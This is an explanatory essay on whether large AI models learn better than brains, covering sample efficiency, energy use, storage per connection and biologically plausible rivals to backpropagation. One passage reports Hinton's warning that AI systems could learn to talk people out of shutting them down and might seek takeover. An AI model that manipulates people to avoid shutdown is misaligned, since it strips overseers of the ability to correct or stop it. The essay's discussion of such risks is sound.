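# Do Large AI Models Learn Better Than the Brain, and What Would That Mean for Risk?

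## What does it mean to learn better than a brain?

Large AI models and brains are both networks that learn by changing the strength of their internal connections. The models run on digital computers and learn from text, images and practice problems, while brains are made of living cells and learn from a lifetime of experience. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, had long thought that computer models were weaker than the brain, MIT Sloan reported. In 2023 he began to argue that the models may be the better learners. Other researchers hold that people still learn far better than any machine. The two camps often measure different things, so this section begins with how each kind of network learns and what "better" could mean.

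### How a large model learns

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its core is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a parameter or weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The program splits text into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Before training, the parameters are random and the output is gibberish.

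Training is a very long series of small corrections. The network receives a stretch of text, say "The capital of Norway is", and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If "Oslo" gets 2 per cent, the network has made a large error. Backpropagation calculates how much each parameter contributed to that error, and the training program shifts every parameter very slightly in the direction that would have made "Oslo" more likely. A single correction achieves almost nothing and may make other predictions slightly worse, but over trillions of tokens the network learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. This stage is called pretraining. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview (*Ilya Sutskever*) that pretraining is appealing because there is an enormous amount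 of data for it and nobody has to think hard about which parts to include.

In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model gets a problem, such as a piece of faulty code, and may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it offers a solution. A grader scores the solution, and training then makes the steps of a successful attempt more likely and those of a failed one less likely. In the simple form that Sutskever described, the model learns nothing until the attempt is over, so the method needs many attempts. In the June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel put the number at hundreds to thousands per task, whereas a student might work through a textbook problem once or twice.

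Engineers write the learning procedure and choose the data, but they do not set the parameters by hand. In the *60 Minutes* interview *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (CBS News, 2023), Hinton compared their work to designing the principle of evolution. People understand the procedure well, but they understand the network it produces much less.

### How a brain learns

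The human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals, and about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them. A synapse is somewhat like a parameter, because its strength determines how much one neuron affects another, and learning changes that strength. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of change. Short-term changes last 10 to 100 milliseconds and shape how a sequence of signals passes from cell to cell. Long-term changes last from minutes to days and inspired the adjustable weights of artificial networks. Neurons also grow new connections and remove old ones, whereas an ordinary language model's layout stays fixed and only its parameters change.

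A brain starts with circuits built under genetic direction, not with random numbers, and some of those circuits work with very little experience. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* uses the phrase "genomic bottleneck" for this inheritance, because anything evolution contributes to seeing, moving and surviving has to pass through the genome, which contains instructions for growing a brain. Learning during life then modifies the resulting structure.

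Children and language models also differ in when they learn. A child keeps learning while acting. A language model learns during training, and its parameters then stay fixed in ordinary use until the developer trains it again. Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik made this their central complaint in a March 2026 paper, which The Indian Express summarised in *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*. They separate learning by observation, such as pretraining, from learning by action, such as reinforcement learning. They argue that in animals the two work together all the time. What an animal sees makes its movements easier to plan, and its movements bring it new things to see. AI developers run the two as separate stages, in an order that people fix in advance.

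### Five measures of learning

"Learns better" can refer to at least five quantities: how much knowledge a network holds per connection, how much data it needs to reach a given skill level, how quickly it learns a new task after training, how much computation and energy it uses, and how much all copies of a model, or all people, learn collectively.

Hinton's best-known argument rests on knowledge per connection. A chatbot can answer questions on tax law, Icelandic grammar and beetle anatomy in the same minute, which no single person could do. Yet Hinton told CBS News that the biggest chatbots of 2023 had only about a trillion connections, against the brain's 100 trillion. Models have grown since, and Patel puts the leading ones at roughly 5 trillion parameters, which is still a twentieth of the brain's count. At first sight, models are far ahead of the brain on this measure.

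People seem to learn from far less data than AI models do, an advantage called sample efficiency. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, much less than any self-driving system has needed. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood, while a leading model trains on close to a million times as many. Animals and people can often learn something from a single instance, as Chiel and colleagues note, but AI systems in training typically cannot.

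Speed on a new task is a separate matter because it leaves out all earlier learning. People can pick up the house rules of an unfamiliar card game in ten minutes, and a chatbot can play, more or less, as soon as somebody pastes in the rules. *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) describes Hinton's comparison with a professional physicist, who absorbs a new experimental result much faster than a school pupil does because she has studied for years. On this view, a model's long training corresponds to the physicist's schooling, and the fair comparison begins after it. The evidence is mixed. *An 8-year-old defeats AI* (University of Amsterdam, 2025) reports that children aged 7 to 9 easily beat four AI models at analogy puzzles such as "horse is to stable as chicken is to coop". The researchers used text because language models did poorly with pictures,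 so the format at least did not favour the children. Stronger models have appeared since, and neither side has an obvious lead.

### Energy and computation

The brain clearly uses less energy to learn than large AI models do. It runs on about 20 watts, which over twenty years adds up to 3.5 megawatt-hours (MWh), or about 18 MWh for the whole body. Training OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 took almost 1,300 MWh, according to an estimate reported in Communications of the ACM. That is some 370 times what the brain uses in twenty years. Foxxe Labs, a small firm, puts the figure for Meta's later model Llama 3.1 405B at 21,600 MWh, or about 6,000 times the brain's use. Makers no longer disclose the figure for their newest models. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) also estimates that a brain's lifetime of learning takes orders of magnitude less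 energy than training a large AI model.

That comparison slightly favors the brain, because a model needs to be trained only once, while every person has to grow and educate a separate brain. If 6,000 people use Llama for their work, each person's share of its training energy is what one brain uses by the age of twenty, and popular models have many more users than that.

Running a trained model takes energy beyond that used to train it, and estimates of how much differ. In the GPT-4 period, The Transmitter estimated that a conversation with a chatbot draws at least 100 times the power of a whole brain. But the chips in a data centre serve many conversations at once, and an estimate that divides the power among them is much lower. Anand, in *LLMs are as energy efficient as brains*, estimates that an office task that takes a person seven hours uses about 135 watt-hours in the brain and between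 50 and 500 in a leading AI system. This is one person's rough calculation, but it suggests that the brain's large advantage in learning need not carry over to doing the work afterwards.

Computation is harder to compare than energy because, as Chiel and colleagues point out, biology has no agreed equivalent of the arithmetic operations used to measure a computer's work. Sutskever raised the possibility that a neuron does more computing than people think. If so, the brain would be using more computation to learn each thing than its low power consumption suggests.

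Part of the reason the brain uses so little energy is that its neurons are mostly silent, firing in the cortex about once every ten seconds, and that it tolerates errors. As many as 90 per cent of the signals arriving at a synapse can fail to get across. A digital computer uses a lot of energy to make sure that a 0 never turns into a 1. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, explained that because digital hardware behaves exactly as specified, the same model can run on any number of machines, and losing one machine does not destroy what the model has learned.

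### Learning by many copies together

Exact copying lets a group of learners acquire more knowledge in total. A teacher may need a year to take a class through one textbook, and the pupils still end up with different, partial versions of what the teacher knows. Identical copies of a model can each train on different data and then average their parameter changes, so every copy benefits from what the others studied. In the abstract for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, Hinton compared this with human education, which he called "a slow and painful process". Claremont McKenna College quotes him giving this sharing as the reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

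The models are plainly ahead of any one person, but the comparison with humanity as a whole is closer. People also pool what they learn, by talking and writing, and this produced most of the text on which models train. The copies' advantage also lies mainly in training, because a model whose parameters stay fixed in use has no new changes to average.

### How two learners can each be the better one

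One learner can be "better" than another by knowing more or by needing less material to learn. Suppose Vera needs to read 1,000 pages to master a topic, and Tom needs only 10. Vera reads much faster, though, and has read 10 million pages to Tom's 20,000, so she has mastered 10,000 topics and he has mastered 2,000. Vera is the better person to ask about a well-documented topic because she knows five times as many, but Tom learns a hundred times more from each page. If only 50 pages exist on a new topic, Tom can master it, but Vera can't because she would need 1,000.

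Vera's 10,000 topics concern capability, meaning what a system can do now, while her 1,000 pages per topic concern learning ability, meaning how much a system improves for a given amount of experience. An exam mark measures capability, but we can't infer learning ability from it unless we also know how much the candidate practised. Sutskever illustrated this to Patel with two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Both he and Patel would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks present models resemble the first student to an even greater degree. He also imagined the reverse case, a superintelligent 15-year-old who knows very little but could learn any job. Such a system would do badly on most of today's tests.

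Research on language models finds that they can perform well on tests without learning efficiently. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews comparisons in which models matched people at judging sentences and sometimes beat them on grammar. On reasoning tasks, the models were mostly less efficient than people at learning and at applying what they had learned. Their scores were high on problems resembling the training data and fell quickly on others. Rising test scores alone are therefore not enough evidence that models are becoming better learners. Patel doubts that sample efficiency in training has improved much in recent years, and credits most of the progress to more and better data.

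### Who disagrees, and why it was thought to matter

Hinton thinks digital networks are probably far better than biological ones at acquiring knowledge. Sutskever thinks people generalise dramatically better than models, even in mathematics and coding, which evolution is unlikely to have prepared them for. Patel takes the data gap as evidence that people are on a different curve altogether. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on how the brain learns, also believes that brains have a learning method today's models lack. The LessWrong essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues against this view. It says that 30 hours of lessons don't measure how much learning driving takes, because a teenager builds on nearly two decades of earlier learning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to Hinton on other grounds, and his *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that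 interview with Geoff Hinton?* disputes many of the broadcast's claims.

Hinton himself drew the link to danger. He reasoned that if machines take in knowledge better than people and can share it among copies, they may soon be much more intelligent than people, and nobody has experience of controlling something more intelligent than themselves. When CBS News asked why people could not just turn such systems off, he answered that the systems would have learned from every novel and every book by Machiavelli how to talk people out of it. He called a takeover a possibility and said it was not clear that anyone could stop the machines from ever wanting one.

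Someone can doubt that today's models learn well and still worry about the risk. When Patel suggested to Sutskever that a system might one day learn as well as a person and also merge what its copies had learned, he called the prospect "very precarious". On that reasoning, the danger is limited partly because today's models are poor at learning from little data, and somebody may fix that weakness. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts an intermediate stage first, in which AI systems doing research need more data than people to learn but think faster, run in greater numbers, and still speed up AI development.

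## Do models hold more knowledge per connection than the brain?

For most of his career, Hinton built neural networks partly to find out how brains work. A change that made a model learn better might be a clue to what the brain was doing. He assumed that models would improve as they became more like the brain. Time (2023) dates his change of mind to February of that year, when he had a "slow eureka moment". He came to think that digital intelligence might already be better than the brain but hadn't been built on the same scale.

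OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and on 1 May Hinton announced that he was leaving Google. He was 75 and found programming harder than he used to, but he also wanted to warn people about AI. Lazarus (2023) reported in *The godfather of AI* that Hinton had been unable to sleep for months.

### Hinton's argument

Two days after the announcement, Hinton explained his reasoning in an interview at EmTech Digital, a technology conference, transcribed on Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*. He compared the models' trillion connections with the brain's 100 trillion, the same counts he later gave CBS News. He said GPT-4 still has a sort of common-sense knowledge about everything, and probably holds a thousand times as much knowledge as a person. He concluded that the models must be much better than the brain at getting knowledge into fewer connections. He thought the reason was backpropagation,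 which "may be a much much better learning algorithm than what we've got".

The interviewer, Will Douglas Heaven, asked Hinton what he meant by "better". Hinton replied that it can "pack more information into only a few connections". This fairly narrow claim doesn't cover sample efficiency or speed on a new task.

If a model knows 1,000 times as much as a person and has a hundredth of the connections, it holds 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection. A slight counting error would be unlikely to explain a difference that large.

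But Hinton did not measure how much either GPT-4 or a person knows, and his figure changed. Hamilton reported another interview that spring in which Hinton said GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. By February 2024 he was saying thousands of times more, according to *We might be doomed, but it's not a new idea*, the University of Oxford's account of a lecture he gave there. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, so the trillion was also an estimate. The argument started from an impression many GPT-4 users shared, and it needs independent numbers.

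### How much a language model can store

One way to compare models with the brain is to measure the knowledge each holds in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Knowing somebody's birthday, out of 365 possible days, takes about 8.5 bits.

In Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li invented large numbers of people and gave each one details such as a birthday, birthplace, university and employer. They picked these details at random, so they knew exactly how many bits of information the biographies contained. They then trained models on the biographies and measured how much of the information each model could reproduce. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter, regardless of their size. Each fact had to appear about 1,000 times in training to reach that rate. With 100 appearances,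 the rate fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

A model with 7 billion parameters can run on a good laptop. At 2 bits per parameter, it can store 14 billion bits of knowledge, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimated is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain combined.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, John Morris and colleagues (2025) measured capacity using random strings instead of biographies. A random string has no pattern, so a model cannot predict the next symbol from a general rule and has to store it. They found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. This figure need not match the one for biographies, because random strings and facts written in English are different material. Both teams worked with models far smaller than GPT-4, so any total for a trillion parameters is an extrapolation.

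### How much a person remembers

In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much information people hold in long-term memory. One method used experiments in which people read text or looked at pictures and later took a memory test. Their scores implied that people add no more than about 2 bits per second to long-term memory. At that rate, someone who is awake for sixteen hours a day needs about 24 years to gather a billion bits. Landauer also allowed for forgetting, and he made separate estimates from how much information people need for tasks that rely on memory. All his estimates were around a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

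A model with a trillion parameters, each storing 2 bits, holds 2 trillion bits. That is 2,000 times Landauer's estimate of a billion bits, which is close to Hinton's guess. At Morris and colleagues' rate of 3.6 bits per parameter, the ratio is 3,600.

The result also holds for models whose sizes are public, so it doesn't depend on guessing the size of GPT-4. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and, at 2 bits per parameter, would hold about 810 times Landauer's figure. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a trillion parameters. The makers of the leading commercial models of 2026 mostly keep their parameter counts secret, but Patel's estimate of 5 trillion would give a ratio of 10,000.

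These ratios favor the model because they compare its full capacity with what a person actually remembers. Some of a model's parameters hold grammar, ways of solving problems, or useless scraps of web pages, and many facts will have appeared in its training far fewer than 1,000 times. In a StarTalk interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Hinton described the current product as an expert who is "not very good" and occasionally tells fibs. Even if only a tenth of the capacity held correct and useful facts, a trillion-parameter model would hold 200 times as much as Landauer's average person remembers. The first half of Hinton's argument, that models hold far more factual knowledge than any person in far fewer connections, seems right.

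### How much a brain could store

Landauer estimated how much people remember, but the brain may have room for much more. Thomas Bartol and colleagues, in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (2015), studied synapses in a small piece of rat hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. They looked for places where one neuron had made two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses in such a pair had received the same signals, so they ought to be equally strong, and any difference in their sizes shows how precisely the brain can set a synapse. Given the full range of sizes in the sample, the differences were small enough to allow about 26 distinguishable strengths, or 4.7 bits per synapse.

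The table shows each rate applied to the whole network. For the brain, this assumes that human synapses resemble rat synapses and that synapses elsewhere in the brain resemble those in the hippocampus.

| | Connections | Bits per connection | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, at Allen-Zhu and Li's rate | 1 trillion | 2 | 2 trillion |
| Model, at Morris and colleagues' rate | 1 trillion | 3.6 | 3.6 trillion |
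| Model of the size Patel estimates | 5 trillion | 2 | 10 trillion |
| Brain's capacity, from Bartol and colleagues | 100 trillion | 4.7 | 470 trillion |
| A person's memories, from Landauer | 100 trillion | 0.00001 | 1 billion |

By this estimate, a synapse can hold slightly more information than a parameter, and the whole brain has 235 times the capacity of a trillion-parameter model. A person's measured memories would take up about one part in 470,000 of the brain's capacity.

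The figure of 4.7 bits may well overstate how much knowledge a synapse holds. It measures how finely the brain can set a synapse, and a network cannot necessarily turn all that precision into retrievable knowledge. For instance, computers commonly use 16 bits to store a parameter, but the models in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments stored only about 2 bits of facts per parameter. If the same ratio applied to the brain, each synapse would hold about 0.6 bits, and the brain could still store about 30 times as much as the model.

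So the brain probably holds little knowledge per connection because its synapses are used for something Landauer did not count or because most of their capacity is unused, not because the connections are poor.

### What the other synapses are doing

A large share of the brain's 100 trillion synapses do work that a chatbot doesn't, such as seeing, walking and controlling breathing, so dividing a person's factual knowledge by all of them is unfair. Nobody knows what share store the sort of knowledge a chatbot has, but suppose it is one in a hundred. The brain would then be using a trillion synapses for that knowledge, the same as the model's number of parameters. The model's advantage per connection would fall from 200,000 times to 2,000 times, which is still large.

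Landauer's billion bits may also be too low, because memory tests mostly measure what people can report or recognise. They leave out skills such as gripping an egg without breaking it, riding a bicycle, or telling when a friend is annoyed, which people also learn from experience and store. Even if these skills made the true total a hundred times larger, a trillion-parameter model would still hold twenty times as much as a person. The skills would have to take up about 2 trillion bits for the two to be equal.

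It is also unclear what counts as a memory. In the StarTalk interview, Hinton described John Dean, a White House lawyer who testified under oath about Watergate meetings without knowing they had been taped. Dean attributed statements to the wrong people and placed people at meetings they had not attended, but he gave a truthful picture of the cover-up. Hinton thinks people and chatbots both rebuild memories this way, filling in plausible details. If he is right, counting exact facts misses some of what people and chatbots know.

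All these corrections together could shrink the ratio by a large factor, but they are unlikely to remove it.

### Many connections and little experience

Hinton raised the most serious difficulty for his own argument. When a StarTalk host asked him in 2026 whether AI systems learn better than people, he answered that they are "solving a slightly different problem from us". A person lives for only 2 or 3 billion seconds, which leaves tens of thousands of connections for every second of life. A language model has about 1 per cent as many connections and gets thousands of times more experience. The model has to fit a huge amount of experience into a small network, while the brain has to get as much as possible out of each experience. In 2023 "thousands of times" described how much the models know, but in the 2026 answer, as The Singju Post reports it, the phrase describes how much experience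 they get.

That difference could produce the whole ratio even if the two learning methods were equally good. Suppose two students take notes in the same way. Ana goes to one lecture, writes five pages, and owns a hundred notebooks of a hundred pages each. Ben goes to a thousand lectures and fills his only notebook, which also has a hundred pages. Ben has 2,000 times as much writing per page of notebook because he went to more lectures and bought less paper, so the ratio doesn't measure how well either of them takes notes.

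The same calculation can be done for language. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English carries roughly one bit per letter, so a token of about four letters carries about 4 bits. A child who perfectly remembered all of Patel's 200 million tokens would reach adulthood with about 800 million bits from language. A trillion-parameter model would still hold 2,500 times as much. A better learning method could not close that gap, because the child has already learned everything those words could teach. People also learn by looking and touching, which this calculation leaves out, but the knowledge that impressed Hinton in GPT-4 was mostly the kind that people write down.

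One of Hinton's own examples also suggests that a learner can know more because it has had more experience. At EmTech Digital, he said that a doctor who has seen 100 million patients would notice trends that a doctor who has seen 1,000 could not. Most people would agree, and would not conclude that the more experienced doctor has a better brain. Hinton added that this doctor must not be too forgetful. A learner needs a good enough method to benefit from so much experience, and backpropagation is clearly good enough.

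Hinton has also attributed the ratio to sharing between copies, which lets a model process far more data than one machine could. The abstract in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* calls this only "one reason". A better learning rule can also contribute, but the more of the ratio that extra data explains, the less evidence the ratio gives that backpropagation is better than whatever the brain does.

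### Is spare capacity a fault?

Holding little knowledge per connection may be a tradeoff for learning quickly, rather than the weakness Hinton's argument takes it to be. Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts so flexibly and creatively because the brain has much more hardware than its stored information requires. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach a given level of performance with fewer examples than smaller ones, which offers some support for the idea that extra connections help when data are scarce. A learner with a short life and plentiful synapses would do well to use many of them, even though its knowledge per connection would then be low.

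Engineers have the opposite incentive, because every extra parameter makes a model more expensive to run, while text was plentiful and nearly free until recently. It therefore makes sense to train a fairly small network on a lot of data. That network will score well on Hinton's measure whether or not its learning method is better than the brain's.

Hinton's evidence shows that backpropagation can store a vast range of usable knowledge in a small network. In the notebook example, Ben had to fit a thousand lectures into a hundred pages, which takes skill to do well. Nobody knows whether the brain's method could do the same, because no brain has ever had to fit so much experience into so few connections. A fair test would give both methods the same number of connections and the same experience, but a human life is too short to take in the trillions of words used to train a large model.

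## Is backpropagation a better learning rule than the brain's?

Nobody can give a person and a model the same trillions of words, so researchers have to compare the learning rules in other ways. People designed backpropagation and know exactly what it does, but the brain's rule is still unknown. In most work on this question, researchers guess what the rule might be and test the guess in simulations or mice.

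### Backpropagation with three connections

A tiny network that learns to predict what happens at a bakery can serve as an example. Its input unit takes the value 1 at the sight of the shop. This unit connects to a middle unit, which connects to two output units. One output predicts the ring of a bell over the door, and the other predicts the smell of bread. Each connection multiplies the signal passing through it by its strength. All three strengths are 1, so the middle unit and both outputs also have the value 1, and the network predicts both the bell and the smell with full confidence.

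One morning the owner takes the bell down. The right answers are now 0 for the bell and 1 for the bread, so the bell prediction is too high by 1 and the bread prediction is correct. Backpropagation works out each connection's share of the blame, starting at the outputs and moving back:

- The bell connection carried a signal of 1, and the error at its end is 1. Its blame is 1 × 1 = 1.
- The bread connection also carried a signal of 1, but the error at its end is 0, so its blame is 0.
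- The connection from the input to the middle unit affected the bell prediction only by way of the bell connection. Its blame is the bell error (1), times the strength of the bell connection (1), times the input (1), which again makes 1.

The program then lowers each connection by a small fraction of its blame. If the fraction is a tenth, the input connection and the bell connection both fall to 0.9. On the next visit the middle unit has the value 0.9 and the bell prediction is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is closer to 0. The bread prediction was correct, but it has also dropped to 0.9 because it depends on the same input connection. It now has an error too, so later visits correct it.

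In symbols, if the input connection has strength *a*, the bell connection has strength *b* and the right answer is *t*, then the bell prediction is *ab*, and a common measure of the error is ½(*ab* − *t*)². A connection's blame is the slope of this measure, meaning how fast the error grows as that connection gets stronger. For *b* the slope is (*ab* − *t*) × *a*, and for *a* it is (*ab* − *t*) × *b*. So working out the blame for *a* requires knowing *b*, the strength of a different connection, which is easy for a computer but very awkward for a brain.

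### Why blame is the hard part

In a network with three connections, a simpler way to find each connection's contribution to the error is to strengthen it slightly, run the network again and see whether the error grows. But a model with a trillion connections would need a trillion extra runs to make a single correction this way. Backpropagation calculates every connection's contribution in one backward pass, which takes only about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

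In his 2014 slides *How to do backpropagation in a brain*, Hinton called learning by random changes inefficient. He asked whether anyone really believed that evolution had failed to find something better, and added "have faith!" At the time, he expected the brain to have a good solution.

Older theories of learning in the brain don't explain how individual neurons could get specific feedback about a mistake. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that the connection between two neurons strengthens when they are active together. As Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn* explains, this works for some simple kinds of learning, but it gives neurons deep inside a network no targeted information about a mistake. The brain also releases chemicals such as dopamine when things go better than expected, but these reach large groups of neurons at once,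 so they can't make one neuron do more and its neighbour do less. A football coach who only tells the team that it lost 2–0 has the same problem, because the goalkeeper and the striker need different advice.

### Why a brain can't run backpropagation as written

Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published their account of backpropagation in 1986, and some neuroscientists soon objected. Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA before turning to neuroscience, wrote in 1989 that the brain was unlikely to use backpropagation.

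The most famous difficulty, which neuroscientists call the weight transport problem, concerns the *b* in the formula for *a*. A synapse carries signals one way, so an error message would have to return through another synapse, and nothing guarantees that the two have the same strength. A neuron also has no access to the strength of a synapse between two other cells.

Timing is also a problem. A computer runs the network forward, stores the value of every unit, and then runs a separate backward pass that doesn't change those values. To do the same, a neuron would have to send its ordinary activity and an error signal at different times, and the neurons receiving them would have to distinguish the two.

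A brain also has to keep perceiving while it learns. Sensory signals travel up through the cortex while feedback travels down, and the two could easily get mixed up. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* (2025) lists several ways earlier models kept them apart. Some used weak feedback connections, some sent the two kinds of signal through different cells, and others had them arrive at different parts of the same cell.

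Hinton's slides also include the objection that neurons send brief spikes, not exact numbers. This objection seems less serious, because the spikes can represent a number on average, and backpropagation copes well with random noise as long as it isn't consistently in one direction.

These objections are good evidence that the brain doesn't run textbook backpropagation, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't use a different rule with similar results.

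### Rules that come close to backpropagation

In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap of Google DeepMind and his colleagues tried to solve the weight transport problem by sending errors back through connections with fixed, random strengths. In the bakery network, the return path might have a strength of 0.4 where backpropagation would use 1. The input connection would then get a blame of 0.4, which is too small but still leads to a correction in the right direction. If the random strength were negative, the correction would go the wrong way at first. The networks learned anyway, because the forward connections gradually aligned with the random return ones. But Quanta Magazine reports that in deeper networks the method needs much more data than backpropagation. That makes it an odd candidate for the brain's learning rule, since the brain seems to learn from very little data.

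Another group of proposals uses changes in a neuron's activity as the error signal. In Hinton's 2014 version, the network makes a prediction, and the output neurons then drift from that prediction towards the right answer. Feedback connections pass the drift down, so neurons in the middle drift too. The rate at which a neuron's activity rises or falls indicates its error, and each synapse changes in proportion to this rate and to the signal it was carrying. One neuron can therefore send both its ordinary signal and its error. Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal proposed a related method in 2017, in which the network settles, is nudged towards the right answer, and settles again. The difference between the two settled states contains all the information backpropagation would have provided.

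When a monkey attends to an object, feedback reaches the neurons that represent it. Pieter Roelfsema of the Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience suggests that this feedback marks the neurons responsible for an action, and that a dopamine signal sent to the whole brain then changes only the marked ones. This process is mathematically basically the same as backpropagation, and Roelfsema told Quanta Magazine that his networks learn only two to three times more slowly than networks trained with backpropagation.

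In December 2022 Hinton published the forward-forward algorithm, which has no backward pass. The network receives real examples, such as a picture of a handwritten 7 with the label 7, and fake ones, such as the same picture with the label 4. Each layer changes its own connections so that its units become more active for real examples and less active for fake ones, without using an error signal from the layers above.

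Hinton compared the forward-forward algorithm with backpropagation on small problems. On a standard set of handwritten digits, both got about 1.4 per cent of the test images wrong, but forward-forward needed about 60 passes through the training data and backpropagation about 20. On small colour photographs, forward-forward got at best about 41 per cent wrong, against 37 to 39 per cent for backpropagation. These results are respectable for a new method, but they don't suggest that the brain could outdo backpropagation by learning this way.

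### A rule that might learn faster

Most of these proposals are attempts to imitate backpropagation, so at best they can match it. Backpropagation changes the connections first, and the activity of the units changes as a result. Prospective configuration, which a group of researchers proposed in 2024, reverses this order. The units first settle into the activity they should have had, and the connections then change to make that activity more likely next time.

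In the bakery network, this means holding the two outputs at what happened, 0 for the bell and 1 for the bread, and letting the middle unit adjust. The sight of the shop and the smell of bread each pull it towards 1, and the missing bell pulls it towards 0. The three pulls are equally strong here, so it settles at the average of 1, 1 and 0, which is two thirds.

Each connection then changes to suit this new value. The input connection produced 1 instead of two thirds, so it weakens. The bell connection also weakens. The bread connection strengthens because it now has to produce a prediction of 1 from a middle unit at only two thirds. Backpropagation left that connection unchanged. The table shows one correction under each rule, with step sizes (0.1 for backpropagation and 0.27 for prospective configuration) that improve the bell prediction by about the same amount.

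| | Before | After backpropagation | After prospective configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input connection | 1 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Bell connection | 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Bread connection | 1 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Bell prediction (right answer 0) | 1 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Bread prediction (right answer 1) | 1 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Prospective configuration damages the bread prediction less than half as much as backpropagation does. Backpropagation calculates each connection's contribution to the error as if all the others would stay the same, but they all change at once and interfere with each other. The problem grows with the number of layers.

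The researchers simulated both rules and tuned the step size separately for each, which makes the comparison fairer. Prospective configuration learned faster than backpropagation in a network of 15 layers. It also did better when the network had few training examples, when it alternated between two tasks, and when it had to correct itself after each example. The advantage was especially large when the right answers kept changing during training. Animals face all of these conditions. Engineers usually avoid them by averaging the corrections from many examples before changing the network, and backpropagation benefits far more from this averaging than prospective configuration does.

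These results are some of the best evidence that a rule suited to the brain could beat backpropagation, but the networks were small and the tasks were ones such as sorting pictures of clothes. Nobody knows whether the advantage would hold in a model with a trillion parameters. The comparison also measured how many examples each rule needed, not how much computation, and letting the units settle before each correction takes a lot of computation on an ordinary machine. A brain might do it efficiently because its neurons all work at once.

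Human behaviour also provides some support for prospective configuration. In one experiment, people moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it off course. The force pushed one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. Later they felt the "blue" force against a red background, and this changed how they moved the next time the background was blue. They seem to have recognised the blue situation from the force and learned about it despite the red background. A small simulated network showed the same effect under prospective configuration but not under backpropagation. This suggests that people work out what situation they are in before they learn from it. The experiment is weaker evidence about synapses, because more abstract theories had already explained the same behaviour.

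### Looking for error signals in the cortex

For a long time, researchers couldn't check whether individual neurons get their own error signals, because they didn't know what any neuron should have done differently. When a pianist plays a wrong note, for example, nobody can say which of the pianist's neurons were too active.

Mark Harnett's group at MIT avoided this problem by inventing a skill for which they knew what the relevant neurons had to do. As MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported in March 2026, the group picked eight to ten neurons in a mouse's brain and linked their activity to a display the mouse could see. To earn a sugary reward, the mouse had to make some of these neurons more active and keep the others quiet. The mice learned to do this within a week.

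Every day, the researchers used a microscope to watch the neurons' cell bodies and dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives signals. The two sets of neurons received opposite error signals at their dendrites while the mice learned. When the team suppressed these signals, the mice failed to learn the task. Harnett called this the first biological evidence of teaching signals for specific neurons in the cortex.

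This is strong evidence that the cortex doesn't learn only from a single broadcast signal. It doesn't show that the cortex uses backpropagation, because most rival rules also give different neurons different signals. The chosen neurons also controlled the display directly, like the output units of a network, so the experiment didn't test whether the cortex can work out how neurons further back in a chain contributed to an error, which is backpropagation's main strength.

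A second group found that activity in dendrites after a mistake can have another explanation. In *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026) trained mice to lick a left or right spout depending on a sound. They then moved both spouts to the right, so a mouse aiming for the right spout's old position often hit the left one. The typical share of right-spout trials with this error rose from 6 to 42 per cent. The mice corrected their movements after only some of these errors, and the researchers found extra dendritic activity that accompanied the corrections rather than errors in general.

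So some of the signals that seem to drive learning may instead help correct the current movement. The two studies don't contradict each other, since they used different tasks, and Harnett's group also blocked the signals and found that learning failed. But the blocking may also disturb a neuron's normal function, so even that test isn't entirely conclusive.

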